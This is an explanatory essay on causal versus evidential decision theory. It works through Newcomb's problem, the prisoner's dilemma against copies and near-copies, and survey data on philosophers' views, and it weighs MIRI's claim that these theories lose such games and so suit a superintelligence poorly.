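# Why standard decision theories lose in predicted-choice games, and what follows for building a superintelligence

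## Two rules for choosing an action, and what it means to lose a game

Decision theory is the study of how an agent (a person, a firm, a machine) should choose when it is unsure how things will turn out. The agent's beliefs and aims are taken as given, and the best act is the one that, in light of those beliefs, best serves those aims. Philosophers have two standard theories, causal decision theory and evidential decision theory, which give the same advice for most everyday choices. Their advice differs in games where someone has forecast the player's choice and already acted on the forecast. In some of those games, followers of one theory or the other end up predictably poorer than people who choose differently.

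### Utility and expected utility

The textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* introduces the basic concepts of decision theory with an example. A hungry person finds a mushroom and can't tell whether it is a paddy straw, which is delicious, or a death cap, which is lethal. Her possible *acts* are eating it and leaving it. The *state* is the part of the situation that determines what each act leads to, in this case the mushroom's species. The possible *outcomes* are being fed, hungry or dead.

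A *utility* is a number for how much the agent wants an outcome. The textbook puts a good meal at +1, hunger at −1 and death at −100. (Utility need not be money and need not be selfish; someone who cares about her neighbours has utilities that take them into account.) Beliefs get numbers too, between 0 and 1, and she is 0.8 confident that the mushroom is a paddy straw. The *expected utility* of an act is the average of the utilities it might bring, each weighted by the probability of the state that would bring it:

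- eating: 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × (−100) = −19.2
- leaving it: 0.8 × (−1) + 0.2 × (−1) = −1

So she should leave it, although eating it would probably turn out fine. The word "expected" is slightly misleading, since it means "average" here and no possible outcome is worth −19.2.

The mushroom is an easy case because eating it has no bearing on its species. Most choices are less tidy. A student is wondering whether to study for an exam, and her utilities, which come from a later chapter of *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, are these:

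| | Passes | Fails |
|---|---|---|
| Studies | 1 | −8 |
| Doesn't study | 5 | −2 |

She looks at the columns and reasons that studying is wasted effort whether she is going to pass or fail, so she may as well go out. This is *dominance* reasoning. One act dominates another if it leads to a better outcome in every state, and in this table not studying dominates studying. The reasoning fails because studying makes her more likely to pass, which means the states in her table depend on which act she chooses.

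One repair uses *conditional probability*, the probability of one thing given another. The probability of passing given that she studies is the probability that she does both, divided by the probability that she studies:

$$P(\text{pass} \mid \text{study}) = \frac{P(\text{pass and study})}{P(\text{study})}$$

Suppose that out of a hundred students like her, 50 study and 45 of those pass, while 50 don't study and 10 of those pass. The probability of passing is then 45/50, or 0.9, given studying, and 10/50, or 0.2, given not studying. Overall, 55 of the hundred pass. If she weights both rows of her table by that 0.55, she gets −3.05 for studying and 1.85 for going out, but this repeats her original mistake of treating her chance of passing as the same whether or not she studies.

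### The evidential rule

Evidential decision theory is the rule that one should choose the act that would be the best news about the outcome. It scores an act $a$ by weighting each outcome $o$ by its probability conditional on the act:

$$EU_{\text{evidential}}(a) = \sum_o P(o \mid a)\, U(o)$$

For the student, studying scores 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−8) = 0.1, and not studying scores 0.2 × 5 + 0.8 × (−2) = −0.6, so she should study.

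The rule needs only probabilities and utilities, not an account of what causes what, which is an attraction to anyone who finds causation murky. But because it divides by the probability of the act, it gives no score to an act that the agent is certain she won't perform. In *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, Soares and Fallenstein (2014) argue that this is a problem for machines, because a deterministic program with an accurate enough description of itself would assign probability zero to every act except the one it is going to take. They think that adding artificial uncertainty is only a partial remedy.

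### The causal rule

A deeper complaint is that evidence is not the same as influence. Paul Weirich's Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, *Causal Decision Theory*, illustrates this with a coin of unknown bias. If the coin lands heads, that is evidence that the next toss will land heads, but the first toss doesn't affect the second. Similarly, an act can be a sign of something good without helping to bring it about. Weirich calls such an act auspicious but not efficacious, and holds that a sensible agent chooses acts for their efficacy.

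Causal decision theory is the rule that one should choose the act whose effects have the highest expected utility, treating whatever the act cannot cause as fixed. In a 1972 letter to fellow philosopher David Lewis, Robert Stalnaker suggested the key step, which is to replace the probability of a state *given* the act with the probability that the state *would* obtain *if* one performed the act. *Counterfactuals and Two Kinds of Expected Utility* (Gibbard and Harper 1981), first circulated in 1976, developed this idea and compared the two resulting kinds of expected utility.

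Conditionals of that sort are awkward when chance comes in. (Is it true of an untossed coin that it would land heads? Perhaps neither that nor its opposite is true.) Lewis's own version avoids them. He takes an average over *causal hypotheses*, each a complete account of how the things the agent cares about do and don't depend on what she does now. Writing $K$ for such a hypothesis,

$$EU_{\text{causal}}(a) = \sum_K P(K)\, U(K \text{ and } a)$$

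The act can't affect which $K$ is true, so the weights $P(K)$ are the same for every act.

Three hypotheses are enough for the student if we assume that nobody passes because she skipped studying, and that the probabilities 0.9 and 0.2 reflect the effect of studying rather than, say, the sort of person who studies. The hypotheses are that she would pass either way (probability 0.2), fail either way (0.1), or pass only if she studies (0.7).

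| Causal hypothesis | Probability | Utility if she studies | Utility if she doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passes either way | 0.2 | 1 | 5 |
| Passes only if she studies | 0.7 | 1 | −2 |
| Fails either way | 0.1 | −8 | −2 |

Studying scores 0.2 + 0.7 − 0.8 = 0.1, and not studying scores 1 − 1.4 − 0.2 = −0.6. These are the same as the evidential scores, so the two rules agree. The dominance argument also no longer applies, because studying is better in the middle row.

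The same rule has a second formulation, which most of the literature on machines prefers. Draw a *causal graph*: a node for each variable and an arrow from each cause to its effect. The student's graph has an arrow from studying to passing, arrows from both of those to her utility, and further arrows running *into* studying from whatever moves her to study, such as ambition or a nagging parent. To evaluate an act, perform an *intervention*. Cut every arrow into the act's node, set the node to the act under consideration, then follow the outgoing arrows and recompute everything downstream. Everything else keeps the value it had. The computer scientist Judea Pearl writes this operation as *do*, and Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, use it to put the two theories into nearly identical form. The evidential rule maximises expected utility given $a$, and the causal rule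 maximises expected utility given $do(a)$:

$$EU_{\text{causal}}(a) = \sum_o P(o \mid do(a))\, U(o)$$

Sjölander (2026), in *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, defines the operation more exactly. Each variable has an equation that determines its value from its causes, and an intervention replaces one of these equations with a constant.

The averaging version and the graph version give the same recommendations in all ordinary cases. To use either, the agent needs a causal picture of her situation as well as the probabilities that the evidential rule requires. Soares and Fallenstein doubt that she can always have such a picture. A machine's act arises from many transistors, possibly spread over several computers, and it isn't obvious how to draw a graph in which that act is a single node with arrows one can cut.

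### When the rules part, and what dominance has to do with it

In a variant of the student example, the hundred students and their results are the same, but studying has no effect on whether they pass. The exam measures only aptitude, and people with aptitude happen to enjoy studying. The graph now has arrows from aptitude to studying and from aptitude to passing, but none from studying to passing.

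The evidential scores don't change, because the conditional probabilities are still 0.9 and 0.2. Studying would still be good news, so the evidential rule still recommends it. For the causal rule, let $p$ be her probability of having the aptitude to pass. Studying scores $9p − 8$ and not studying scores $7p − 2$. The second is larger by $6 − 2p$, which is at least 4 for any $p$, so the causal rule recommends going out.

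(Defenders of the evidential rule have a reply, which philosophers call the tickle defence. A student who already knows how much she enjoys studying has all the evidence about her aptitude that the act could provide, so for her the conditional probabilities would be equal and the evidential rule would send her out too. The reply depends on her knowing her own motives well enough.)

We can also write the evidential score as an average over the causal hypotheses, but with weights $P(K \mid a)$ instead of the causal rule's $P(K)$. If the act is no evidence about which hypothesis is true, the weights are equal and the two rules give the same advice. Their advice can differ only when the act is correlated with something that matters to the agent and that the act does not cause.

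This also settles what dominance reasoning is worth to each side. Suppose act $a$ does better than act $b$ under every causal hypothesis. The causal rule must then prefer $a$, because the difference between the scores is

$$\sum_K P(K)\,[\,U(K \text{ and } a) − U(K \text{ and } b)\,]$$

and every bracket is positive. The agent doesn't even need to know the probabilities. The evidential rule offers no such guarantee, since it weights $a$ by one set of probabilities and $b$ by another.

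Evidential theorists accept dominance too, and everybody agrees that it works only when the states are independent of the acts, as the first exam table showed. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* traces the whole disagreement to the kind of independence required. Causal theorists require that the act have no influence on the states, while evidential theorists require that it carry no information about them, and each side thinks the other is repeating the student's mistake. Spencer and Wells, in *Why Take Both Boxes?*, give counterexamples to the causal version of dominance but still argue for the standard causal verdict on other grounds.

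### Predictors, policies and losing

Like aptitude, a forecast can correlate with an act that doesn't cause it. A *predictor* is a party that forecasts the player's choice and acts on the forecast, and a *predicted-choice game* is one whose payoffs depend on that forecast. Such games are usually called "Newcomb-like problems" in the literature. The choice comes too late to cause the forecast, but the two correlate if the predictor is any good. The predictor doesn't have to be perfect. Soares and Fallenstein give the example of programmers who understand a machine well enough to predict its choice 90% of the time.

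In an invented example, an insurer sets a motorist's premium at the start of the year. It charges £300 if it predicts that she won't drive at night and £900 if it predicts that she will. She pays in December and doesn't learn the amount until then. Driving at night is worth £200 to her. The prediction is right nine times in ten, both for motorists who drive at night and for those who don't.

By June the premium is already set. Driving at night leaves her £200 better off whether the premium is £300 or £900, so driving dominates, and causal decision theory recommends it.

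Now look at the matter from before the forecast. A *policy* is a rule that assigns an act to each observation the player might make. The motorist observes nothing relevant, so her policies are simply "drive" and "don't". (If the bill arrived in January she would have four, including "drive only if the premium is high".) The *policy value* is the expected payoff of following a policy, calculated before the predictor makes the forecast and before the player observes anything. In pounds:

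- don't drive: 0.9 × (−300) + 0.1 × (−900) = −360
- drive: 0.9 × (200 − 900) + 0.1 × (200 − 300) = −640

From here on, a theory *loses* a game if following it has a lower policy value than some other policy open to the same player. Causal decision theory loses this game by £280. A player can have bad luck without losing. Someone who walks away from a mushroom that turns out to be an edible paddy straw misses a meal, but she hasn't lost, because no policy available to her had a higher value.

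The example assumes that the forecast responds to the motorist's own policy, which nine-in-ten accuracy alone doesn't show. Suppose the insurer looks only at age and postcode. It might still be right nine times in ten across its customers, if habits follow age and postcode closely enough, but this motorist's premium would be the same whichever policy she had. "Drive" would then have the higher policy value by the full £200, and causal decision theory would not lose. Between these two cases, the result depends on how much her being a night driver raises the probability of the £900 premium. The gap between premiums is £600, so driving loses if the probability rises by more than a third (in the original case it rose by 0.8). Sjölander derives a similar threshold, and in his model the comparison between the theories depends on whether the agent's way of deciding affects the prediction.

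Sjölander also complains that writers in this field keep claiming that one theory outperforms another without saying what good performance is. The complaint seems fair, though there are exceptions. Yudkowsky and Soares measure performance by the utility an agent would get on average if she faced the same dilemma repeatedly. Sjölander's own measure is the average utility in a population if a policy-maker could set everyone's decision theory. Policy value resembles both, but it evaluates what the player does rather than the theory she holds, so it leaves out side effects such as a theory making its followers miserable with introspection. The definition also doesn't settle whether losing is a fault in a theory, which philosophers dispute. Greene (2018), in *Success-First Decision Theories*, denies that the money evidential theorists make in such games vindicates their theory.

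This report examines the claim that losses of this kind make existing decision theories an inadequate basis for building a superintelligence, a machine far more capable than any human. Soares (2014) made this claim in *Why Ain't You Rich?*, a talk at Purdue University on 18 September of that year. The abstract, published by his employer, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), cites "many games where modern decision theories lose systematically". Soares and his colleague Benja Fallenstein set out the technical case in the paper on idealized decision theory.

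## Newcomb's problem

"Newcomb-like" problems are named after a game that the physicist William Newcomb devised and that Nozick (1969) introduced to other philosophers in *Newcomb's Problem and Two Principles of Choice*. The player has two boxes. The open one holds $1,000, and the closed one holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. She may take the closed box alone or both boxes.

A being with a remarkable record of predicting people has already predicted what she will do. It put the million in the closed box if it expected her to take only that box, and left the closed box empty if it expected her to take both. Nothing she does now will change what is in either box. She knows all this, and she knows that the being has often been right about other players, many of them much like her. As far as she knows, it has never been wrong about her.

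| | Predictor expected one box | Predictor expected both |
|---|---|---|
| Takes the closed box only | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Takes both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Nozick noticed that almost everyone he asked found the answer obvious, but that they split about evenly over what it was, and each half tended to think the other was being silly. People who would take only the closed box are called one-boxers, and those who would take both boxes are called two-boxers. *What Nozick Did for Decision Theory* (Schmidtz and Wright, 2008) recounts that Nozick returned to the problem in 1974 and 1993.

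### What each rule recommends

Let *p* be the predictor's accuracy, and suppose that it is the same for players who take one box as for players who take both. A player who takes one box finds the million with probability *p*, and a player who takes both finds it with probability 1 − *p*. In dollars, the evidential scores are:

$$EU_{\text{evidential}}(\text{one box}) = 1{,}000{,}000\,p$$

$$EU_{\text{evidential}}(\text{both}) = 1{,}000{,}000\,(1-p) + 1{,}000$$

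Taking one box scores higher when 2,000,000*p* is more than 1,001,000, or when *p* is above 0.5005, so the predictor needs to be only slightly better than chance. The threshold is this low because the closed box may hold a thousand times as much as the open one. If the closed box could hold only $10,000, the threshold would be 0.55.

For the causal rule, let *q* be the player's probability that the million is already in the box. Her act can't affect that, so *q* is the same in both lines:

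$$EU_{\text{causal}}(\text{one box}) = 1{,}000{,}000\,q$$

$$EU_{\text{causal}}(\text{both}) = 1{,}000{,}000\,q + 1{,}000$$

Taking both boxes is worth $1,000 more than taking only one for every *q*, and the calculation doesn't involve *p*. The causal rule therefore recommends both boxes however accurate the predictor is, and the two rules disagree whenever *p* exceeds 0.5005.

The two kinds of player do very differently on average:

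| Accuracy | One-boxers' average | Two-boxers' average | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | $990,000 | $11,000 | $979,000 |
| 60% | $600,000 | $401,000 | $199,000 |

With a 99% accurate predictor, one two-boxer in a hundred gets $1,001,000 and the other ninety-nine get $1,000 each. At 60%, two-boxers do much better, but they still average $199,000 less than one-boxers. Nozick nevertheless presumed that everybody would take both boxes with a 60% predictor, and he thought it crucial to the puzzle that the predictor be almost certain to be right. Neal (2026), in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, doubts this and expects that many people would still take one. Anyone who switches between 99% and 60% is following neither rule, since neither rule's recommendation changes in that range.

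As in the insurance example, these averages give the value of each policy only if the prediction depends on the player's own policy. If it does, causal decision theory loses by the amounts in the last column.

### The case for both boxes

David Lewis, whose version of the causal rule averages over causal hypotheses, was a two-boxer. Lewis (1981) argues in *Why Ain'cha Rich?* that the million is either there or not, and that he has no choice between taking it and leaving it. He can choose only whether to take the thousand. His reason for taking both boxes is a counterfactual conditional: if he took only one, he would be a thousand poorer than he will be after taking both.

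He adds that his decision theory is Gibbard and Harper's (1978) or something similar. On their approach, the player asks how probable it is that she *would* get a million *if* she took only the closed box. She would get it if the money is already there and not otherwise, so the probability is *q*. For the same reason, the probability that she would get $1,001,000 by taking both boxes is also *q*. The predictor's record may help her estimate *q*, but she doesn't need the estimate.

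There is an obvious objection. If she took only one box, wouldn't the predictor have foreseen it, and wouldn't the box be full? Lewis calls conditionals of this sort back-tracking, because they reason from the act to what must have happened before it, and they don't persuade him. (Take a man who wears a tie only for job interviews. There is a sense in which, if he were wearing a tie today, he would have an interview. He still can't get an interview by putting on a tie.)

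If the back of the closed box were glass, a friend of the player standing behind it could see whether it held a million dollars or nothing. Either way, she would hope that the player takes both boxes. The player knows this without being told, and it seems perverse to ignore what a better-informed friend would advise.

The usual argument for taking both boxes is dominance, but Spencer and Wells defend the same choice with a principle linking rational choice to guidance and to maximising *actual* value. The player doesn't know how much either act is actually worth, but she knows that taking both is worth $1,000 more than taking one.

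### The case for one box

Soares, in *An introduction to Newcomblike problems*, agrees that the player can no longer affect the predictor. But he thinks the two-boxer makes a mistake when she reasons that she should take both boxes *no matter what* the probability is that the closed one is full. The predictor based its forecast on how she makes decisions, so that probability is high if her way of deciding leads to one box and low if it leads to both.

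When a causal decision theorist evaluates taking one box, she imagines changing her act but not the prediction. If she is a committed two-boxer, this mostly means imagining that she takes one box and finds it empty, which would mean that a predictor who is hardly ever wrong was wrong about her. Soares calls this a bad counterfactual, because if she had been running a procedure that always took one box, the predictor would have acted differently. He suggests two ways to see this. She could notice that she would like to commit now to taking one box, or she could imagine that the predictor works by simulating people, so she can't be sure she isn't the simulation.

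An evidential decision theorist can justify taking one box without the argument about procedures, because taking one box is strong evidence that it contains the larger prize.

The paper *Two-boxing is irrational* challenges two-boxers using the counterfactuals they themselves rely on. An undecided player thinks it very likely that if he takes both boxes, he will get just $1,000. He therefore seems to have good reason to say "if I were to take both, I would only get a thousand", and it would be bizarre for him to say that he would get $1,001,000. The paper grants that if he takes one box, he will leave behind a thousand dollars that he could have had.

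"If I take both boxes, I will get only a thousand dollars" and "If I take both boxes, I will get a thousand dollars more than if I take one" both sound right as descriptions of what would happen, so ordinary English doesn't settle which should guide a choice. The first lets the prediction vary with the act, while the second holds it fixed. I think two-boxers have the stronger case when the question is what to do in front of the boxes. One-boxers do better when the question is what sort of decision-maker to be before the predictor arrives, but a causal theorist can agree with them there, since changing one's ways at that stage might still *cause* the million to be in the box.

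One-boxers have a blunter argument too, the taunt in Lewis's title: if two-boxers are so smart, why aren't they rich?

### How philosophers divide

In October and November 2020, Bourget and Chalmers invited 7,685 academic philosophers, most of them in English-speaking countries, to take the PhilPapers Survey, and 1,785 completed it (*Philosophers on Philosophy*, 2023). Of the 1,071 who answered the question on Newcomb's problem, 418 (39.0%) accepted or leaned towards taking both boxes, 334 (31.2%) accepted or leaned towards taking one, and about 30% gave some other answer. The other 714 skipped the question or said they weren't familiar enough with it, according to the survey's website (PhilPeople, *Survey Results*).

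Philosophers also favoured two boxes in an earlier round in 2009. The post *Why do theists, undergrads, and Less Wrongers favor one-boxing on Newcomb?* gives the figures for 931 respondents: 292 for both boxes (31.4%), 198 for one (21.3%) and 441 for neither. Bourget and Chalmers warn against comparing these totals with those from eleven years later, when both camps appear larger. The 2009 survey covered only 99 departments, its percentages included people who skipped the question or didn't know the problem, and it made it harder to endorse more than one answer.

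Specialists lean much further towards two boxes. Of the 48 decision theorists who answered in 2020, 73% favoured both boxes and 21% favoured one, according to the post *2020 PhilPapers Survey Results*. The sample is small, and the result doesn't show whether studying decision theory turns people into two-boxers or whether people who find the causal argument compelling are the ones who take up the subject. Bourget and Chalmers don't offer their results as a guide to the truth, because they think it's unclear whether philosophy tends to converge on it.

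### How does the predictor do it?

Two papers from 2026 try to make progress by specifying the predictor more precisely. Neal, a statistician, thinks the debate has gone on for fifty-seven years because philosophers haven't treated the problem as something that could happen. He quotes the philosopher Arif Ahmed, who calls it a science-fictional situation that no real person ever has faced or ever will. Ahmed may be right about a near-perfect predictor, but the two rules disagree once accuracy exceeds 0.5005, and Neal argues that ordinary statistical methods could reach that accuracy. People with different backgrounds differ, on average, in almost everything, so presumably they also differ in how they play this game.

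Neal lists the conditions a real case would have to meet. The player needs plenty of time to think after the predictor has filled the boxes, since earlier thinking could influence the prediction. The players can't all be perfectly rational, because then they would all choose the same way and the prediction would be trivial. The most demanding condition is that, given her choice, nothing the player knows about herself should change her estimate of the predictor's accuracy.

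A story by Viger, Hefer and Viger, which Neal discusses, shows how easily that condition fails. A philosophy graduate student is a contestant on a game show whose predictor is right 99% of the time. The predictor asked her only whether she was a philosophy graduate student. She takes both boxes and wins $1,000. The story makes fun of two-boxers, but Neal points out that she could have worked out beforehand that the closed box was empty, because she knew what the predictor knew about her and that philosophy graduate students nearly always take both. Given that knowledge, taking one box would not have been evidence that the closed box held a million dollars, so under the evidential rule she should also have taken both.

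Neal tries to repair the story by supposing that the student has just started her degree, after a career in military intelligence, and hasn't heard what the other students think. If she considers herself a typical student, her own choice is evidence about what the others do, and so about the prediction. If she thinks her past makes her unusual, the 99% figure for students is weak evidence about her own case.

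Neal concludes that she should take both boxes when the conditions do hold and the predictor works from categories like these. He argues mainly from common sense about concrete cases, supported by a simpler "impersonal" version of the problem meant to draw on everyday causal intuitions. A committed one-boxer may not share those intuitions.

Neal's verdict changes for a predictor that is almost never wrong. He argues that building one would require simulating the player's thoughts in detail. On a functionalist view of consciousness, which holds that whether something has a mind depends on how it works, not on what it is made of, the simulation would be conscious too. The player then can't tell whether she is the real person or the simulation, and he concludes that both rules recommend taking one box.

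A rough calculation shows why the causal rule would agree. Suppose she thinks it equally likely that she is either, and that if she is the simulation she still cares how much the real player wins. If she is the simulation, taking one box *causes* the million to be there. If she is the real player, it costs her $1,000. The causal advantage of taking one box is

$$0.5 \times 1{,}000{,}000 - 0.5 \times 1{,}000 = 499{,}500$$

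and it stays positive as long as her probability of being the simulation is above 1 in 1,001. Neal allows that one might think this breaks the rules of Newcomb's problem, and it does seem to, since the player's choice may now come before the prediction. He adds a complication: if the predictor runs several unreliable simulations, the player may do best to choose at random.

Sjölander leaves the predictor's method open and focuses on what influences the prediction. His causal model has one variable for the player's decision theory and another for everything else the predictor uses, such as age, sex and education. An arrow runs from the decision theory to the prediction, but none runs from the act to the prediction, because the prediction came first. He imagines a predictor who picks up on things that a person's way of deciding might affect, such as eye movements, body language or neural activity.

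He assumes that the players' beliefs about the relevant averages are correct, and that the predictor is accurate enough for the evidential rule to recommend one box. Now let Δ be the difference between two probabilities: that the predictor forecasts "both" if a policy-maker has made everyone follow the causal rule, and that it does so if she has made everyone follow the evidential rule. Under the causal rule everyone collects the thousand in the open box, but each person's chance of the million is lower by Δ. The difference in average winnings is

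$$\text{causal} - \text{evidential} = 1{,}000 - 1{,}000{,}000\,\Delta$$

so the causal rule comes out ahead only if Δ is below 0.001. Sjölander also proves that, when the relevant beliefs are correct, the causal rule does at least as well as the evidential rule in any problem where a person's decision theory affects her utility only through her act. Newcomb's problem falls outside that result if her theory also affects what is in the box.

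If the predictor is right with probability *p* whichever rule the policy-maker imposes, then Δ equals 2*p* − 1, so Δ is above 0.001 exactly when *p* is above 0.5005. But if the predictor looks only at age and education, Δ is zero, and people would be $1,000 better off on average if the policy-maker made everyone a causal theorist rather than an evidential theorist.

Neal would also have the player take both boxes against that predictor. Neal and Sjölander disagree about a predictor who detects some trace of how the player tends to decide, without simulating her. With a Δ of 0.5, Sjölander's measure favours the evidential rule by $499,000. On Neal's reasoning, the player should still take both boxes, because whatever trace the predictor found has already had its effect by the time she chooses.

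## The prisoner's dilemma against a copy

Causal theorists often answer Newcomb's problem by saying that the predictor simply rewards people for being irrational. That answer is harder to give in the prisoner's dilemma, where nobody hands out rewards for a way of thinking. Two players in separate rooms each choose whether to cooperate or defect. They both do better if both cooperate than if both defect, but each of them does better by defecting, whatever the other does. (In the story behind the name, the police hold two suspects apart and offer each a lighter sentence for confessing.)

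Soares and Fallenstein use the following payoffs, with the row player's listed first:

| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperates | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| Defects | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

The players are two identical deterministic programs, and each knows they are identical. They play once, so neither can punish the other later. Each wants the highest payoff for itself and doesn't care what the other gets, so it would cooperate only to raise its own payoff.

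The causal graph has an arrow from each player's act to the payoffs, but none from one act to the other. When the causal rule intervenes on one player's act, the other's therefore stays as it was. Let *p* be the probability that the copy cooperates:

- cooperating: 2*p* + 0 × (1 − *p*) = 2*p*
- defecting: 3*p* + 1 × (1 − *p*) = 2*p* + 1

Defecting is worth 1 more than cooperating for every *p*, so causal decision theory defects. The copy runs the same program, so it also defects, and each gets 1. Two copies of a program that cooperated would get 2 each. Cooperating therefore has a policy value of 2 and defecting a policy value of 1, so causal decision theory loses the game by 1.

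The particular numbers don't matter, as Altair (2013) shows in *A Comparison of Decision Algorithms on Newcomblike Problems*. Call the four payoffs, from worst to best, $u_1$ (cooperating alone), $u_2$ (both defect), $u_3$ (both cooperate) and $u_4$ (defecting alone). The causal advantage of defecting is

$$p\,(u_4 - u_3) + (1-p)\,(u_2 - u_1)$$

which is positive in every prisoner's dilemma.

*Causal decision theory is unsatisfactory* presents the same game with tokens worth $100 or $200. It grants that anyone playing against a causal decision theorist should keep her token, because she will get nothing in return for giving it away. It objects only to keeping the token against a copy of oneself. One player sits in a red room and the other in a green one, so two copies of a person wouldn't see quite the same thing. The post therefore suggests that a player write a deterministic program that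 can't tell red from green, and let it play against a copy of itself.

The causal graph misses the connection between the copies, which is like the connection between two calculators working on the same problem. In an example Altair adapted from Yudkowsky, Mayan engineers and Chinese cartographers who have never heard of each other each build a calculating device and use it to multiply 758,439 by 990,452. Someone who hasn't worked out the product gives a 50% chance that its third digit is odd. If she then learns that the Chinese device shows an odd digit, and she knows that both devices work, she should be sure that the Mayan one shows an odd digit too. A graph with no arrow between the devices leaves her at 50%. Adding a common cause for how the devices came to be built doesn't help if she already knows how they are built.

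A causal theorist can accept all this as an account of what a player should believe about her copy, but disputes whether this kind of connection should count when the player decides what to do.

### An opponent who is only similar

Few people ever meet an exact copy of themselves, so replace the copy with an opponent who makes the same choice as the player with probability *q*, whichever choice that is. The expected payoffs conditional on each act are:

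- cooperating: 2*q* + 0 × (1 − *q*) = 2*q*
- defecting: 1 × *q* + 3 × (1 − *q*) = 3 − 2*q*

Cooperating scores higher when 4*q* is more than 3, or when *q* is above 0.75.

| Probability of a match | Cooperating | Defecting |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 1.8 | 1.2 |
| 0.75 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 2 |

Soares and Fallenstein raise the 0.9 case to answer the objection that exact copies are too rare to matter, and they think cooperating in that case is prudent.

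The causal rule still recommends defecting when the opponent's choice matches the player's with probability 0.9. A player who is sure she will defect puts the chance that her opponent cooperates at 0.1, so her expected payoff under the causal rule is 0.2 for cooperating and 1.2 for defecting. Defectors do average 1.2 against such an opponent, but cooperators average 1.8. A causal theorist still considers 0.2 the right figure for this player, because she would be cooperating against an opponent who will probably defect.

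*q* is different from the probability that the two players will do the same thing. J. Howard Sobel pointed out in 1985 that a player can be almost certain that they will match without her act being evidence about the other's. Suppose she is 99% sure that she will defect and, on separate grounds, 99% sure that the other player will. She is then about 98% sure that they will match. But if she cooperated, she would still expect the other to defect, so even under the evidential rule cooperating scores 0.02 and defecting 1.02. Resemblance between the players supports cooperating only if one player's choice is evidence about the other's.

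### Two Newcomb problems side by side

Lewis (1979) argues in *Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem* that the two puzzles differ only in inessential details. Each of his prisoners is offered a transparent box containing $1,000, and Lewis calls taking it "ratting". A prisoner who declines the box gets nothing for declining, but his partner receives $1 million.

Each prisoner can take a thousand or leave it. He also gets a million if and only if the other prisoner leaves his own thousand, and nothing he does now affects whether he gets it. A player in Newcomb's problem is in the same position, except that her million depends on a prediction that she won't take her thousand.

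Lewis closes this gap in stages. The prediction needn't come before the choice, as long as the choice can't influence it. In fact, no one has to make a prediction. The million only has to depend on the result of some process that *could* support one. For example, a computer could control the machine that puts the money in the box, with nobody looking at its output. The best process of this kind is simulation, which means making a replica of the player, putting it in the same situation and seeing what it does. A replica might be an atom-for-atom duplicate, a pattern of bits or even an arrangement of beads on an abacus, and some replicas are much better than others. The most readily available replica is another person facing the same choice, such as the other prisoner.

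He won't usually be a good replica, but he doesn't have to be. Lewis takes the average of two probabilities, that the process predicts correctly if the player takes the thousand and that it does so if she declines it. Let *r* be the value of the thousand divided by the value of the million. The two rules disagree when

$$\text{average reliability} > \frac{1+r}{2}$$

With Lewis's payoffs, *r* is 0.001 and the threshold is 0.5005, as in Newcomb's problem. The same formula gives the threshold of 0.75 in Soares and Fallenstein's game. Defecting there adds 1 to a player's payoff whatever the other player does, and the other player's cooperation adds 2, so *r* is one half.

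José Luis Bermúdez objects that prisoners who are confident of choosing alike can't take seriously the outcomes in which they choose differently. He thinks this leaves them only two outcomes to consider, so they are no longer in a prisoner's dilemma. Céspedes (2013), in *There are replicas and replicas*, defends Lewis's position. The objection has some force when the prisoners are near-perfect copies, but Lewis's argument doesn't depend on such copies. If two prisoners match 51% of the time, all four outcomes are open to them, and the two rules already give different answers with the sums of money Lewis uses.

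If Lewis is right, anyone who would take one box because the predictor is reliable should also cooperate with a sufficiently similar partner. Lewis would take both boxes and defect. He thinks defecting is rational no matter how similar the prisoners are or how certain they are that they will choose the same way, because neither prisoner's choice affects the other's.

He also replies to people who distrust their intuitions about cases as outlandish as Newcomb's problem. Prisoner's dilemmas, he points out, are "deplorably common in real life". But the two rules recommend different choices in a real dilemma only if the other player's choice is closely enough tied to one's own. With a million at stake against a thousand, a faint resemblance between the players is enough. When defecting is worth half as much as the other's cooperation, as in the 2-and-1 game, the average match has to be above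 75%, and one stranger's choice may well not be that good a guide to another's. Programs can be much closer replicas of each other, and experimenters have since had language models play games like this against similar models.

### Deterministic twins and "control"

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith considers a game against an exact copy a stronger case against causal decision theory than any game against a predictor. In his 2021 version, the player is a deterministic AI system that wants money only for itself. The authorities copy it, put the two systems far apart and give them the same inputs: a simulated room, a whiteboard and some markers. Each can either send the other a million dollars or take a thousand for itself.

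The copies are so far apart that even a light-speed signal would arrive too late to affect the other's choice. The causal rule therefore says to take the thousand. Carlsmith finds this "totally crazy". Unless one of the computers malfunctions, the two copies logically must do the same thing, so the player will get either a million or a thousand. The calculation that favours defecting relies on outcomes in which only one copy sends the money, and those outcomes can't occur.

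The whiteboards make the connection vivid. If the player wants certain words to appear on its copy's whiteboard, it only has to write them on its own. If someone offered it ten million dollars to make the two boards differ, it would fail whatever it tried. Carlsmith concludes that the player *controls* what its copy does, in the sense that matters for choosing, although it doesn't cause the copy's actions.

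This kind of control can extend to the past. Suppose the copying happens on Monday and the choice on Friday. Monday's program, together with the inputs still to come, already determined what both copies would do. Carlsmith assumes compatibilism, the view that an agent can choose freely even if its choice is determined. He argues that the player can therefore settle on Friday what Monday's program was going to produce. This doesn't change anything about Monday, just as an ordinary choice in a deterministic world doesn't change the future from one thing into another.

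Leslie (1991) had made a similar argument about a double in another half of the universe. If he wants a bird killed there, he need only throw a stone in the right way here. He called this "quasi-causing" and thought it as good as real causation for getting things done. Hammond (2008) calls it "quasi-magical" thinking when players act as if their behaviour affected other people's without believing that it does. Standard game theory excludes such players, although Hammond notes that their "rational folly" can sustain cooperation.

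A causal theorist could justify taking one box in Newcomb's problem because she might be the predictor's simulation, but she can't use the same argument to cooperate in Carlsmith's twin case. The argument works only if the simulation cares how much the real player wins. Each twin cares only about its own money, so a player who can't tell which copy it is still gets a thousand more by defecting, according to the causal calculation.

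Carlsmith doesn't think the copy has to be perfect, but he admits that the intuition is weaker when it isn't. An exact copy makes the same choice as the player even when she acts on a whim, whereas a near-copy might match her when a million dollars is at stake but choose differently once they start playing around. He would cooperate if the correlation held up under the real incentives.

### Whether the copy's act is already fixed

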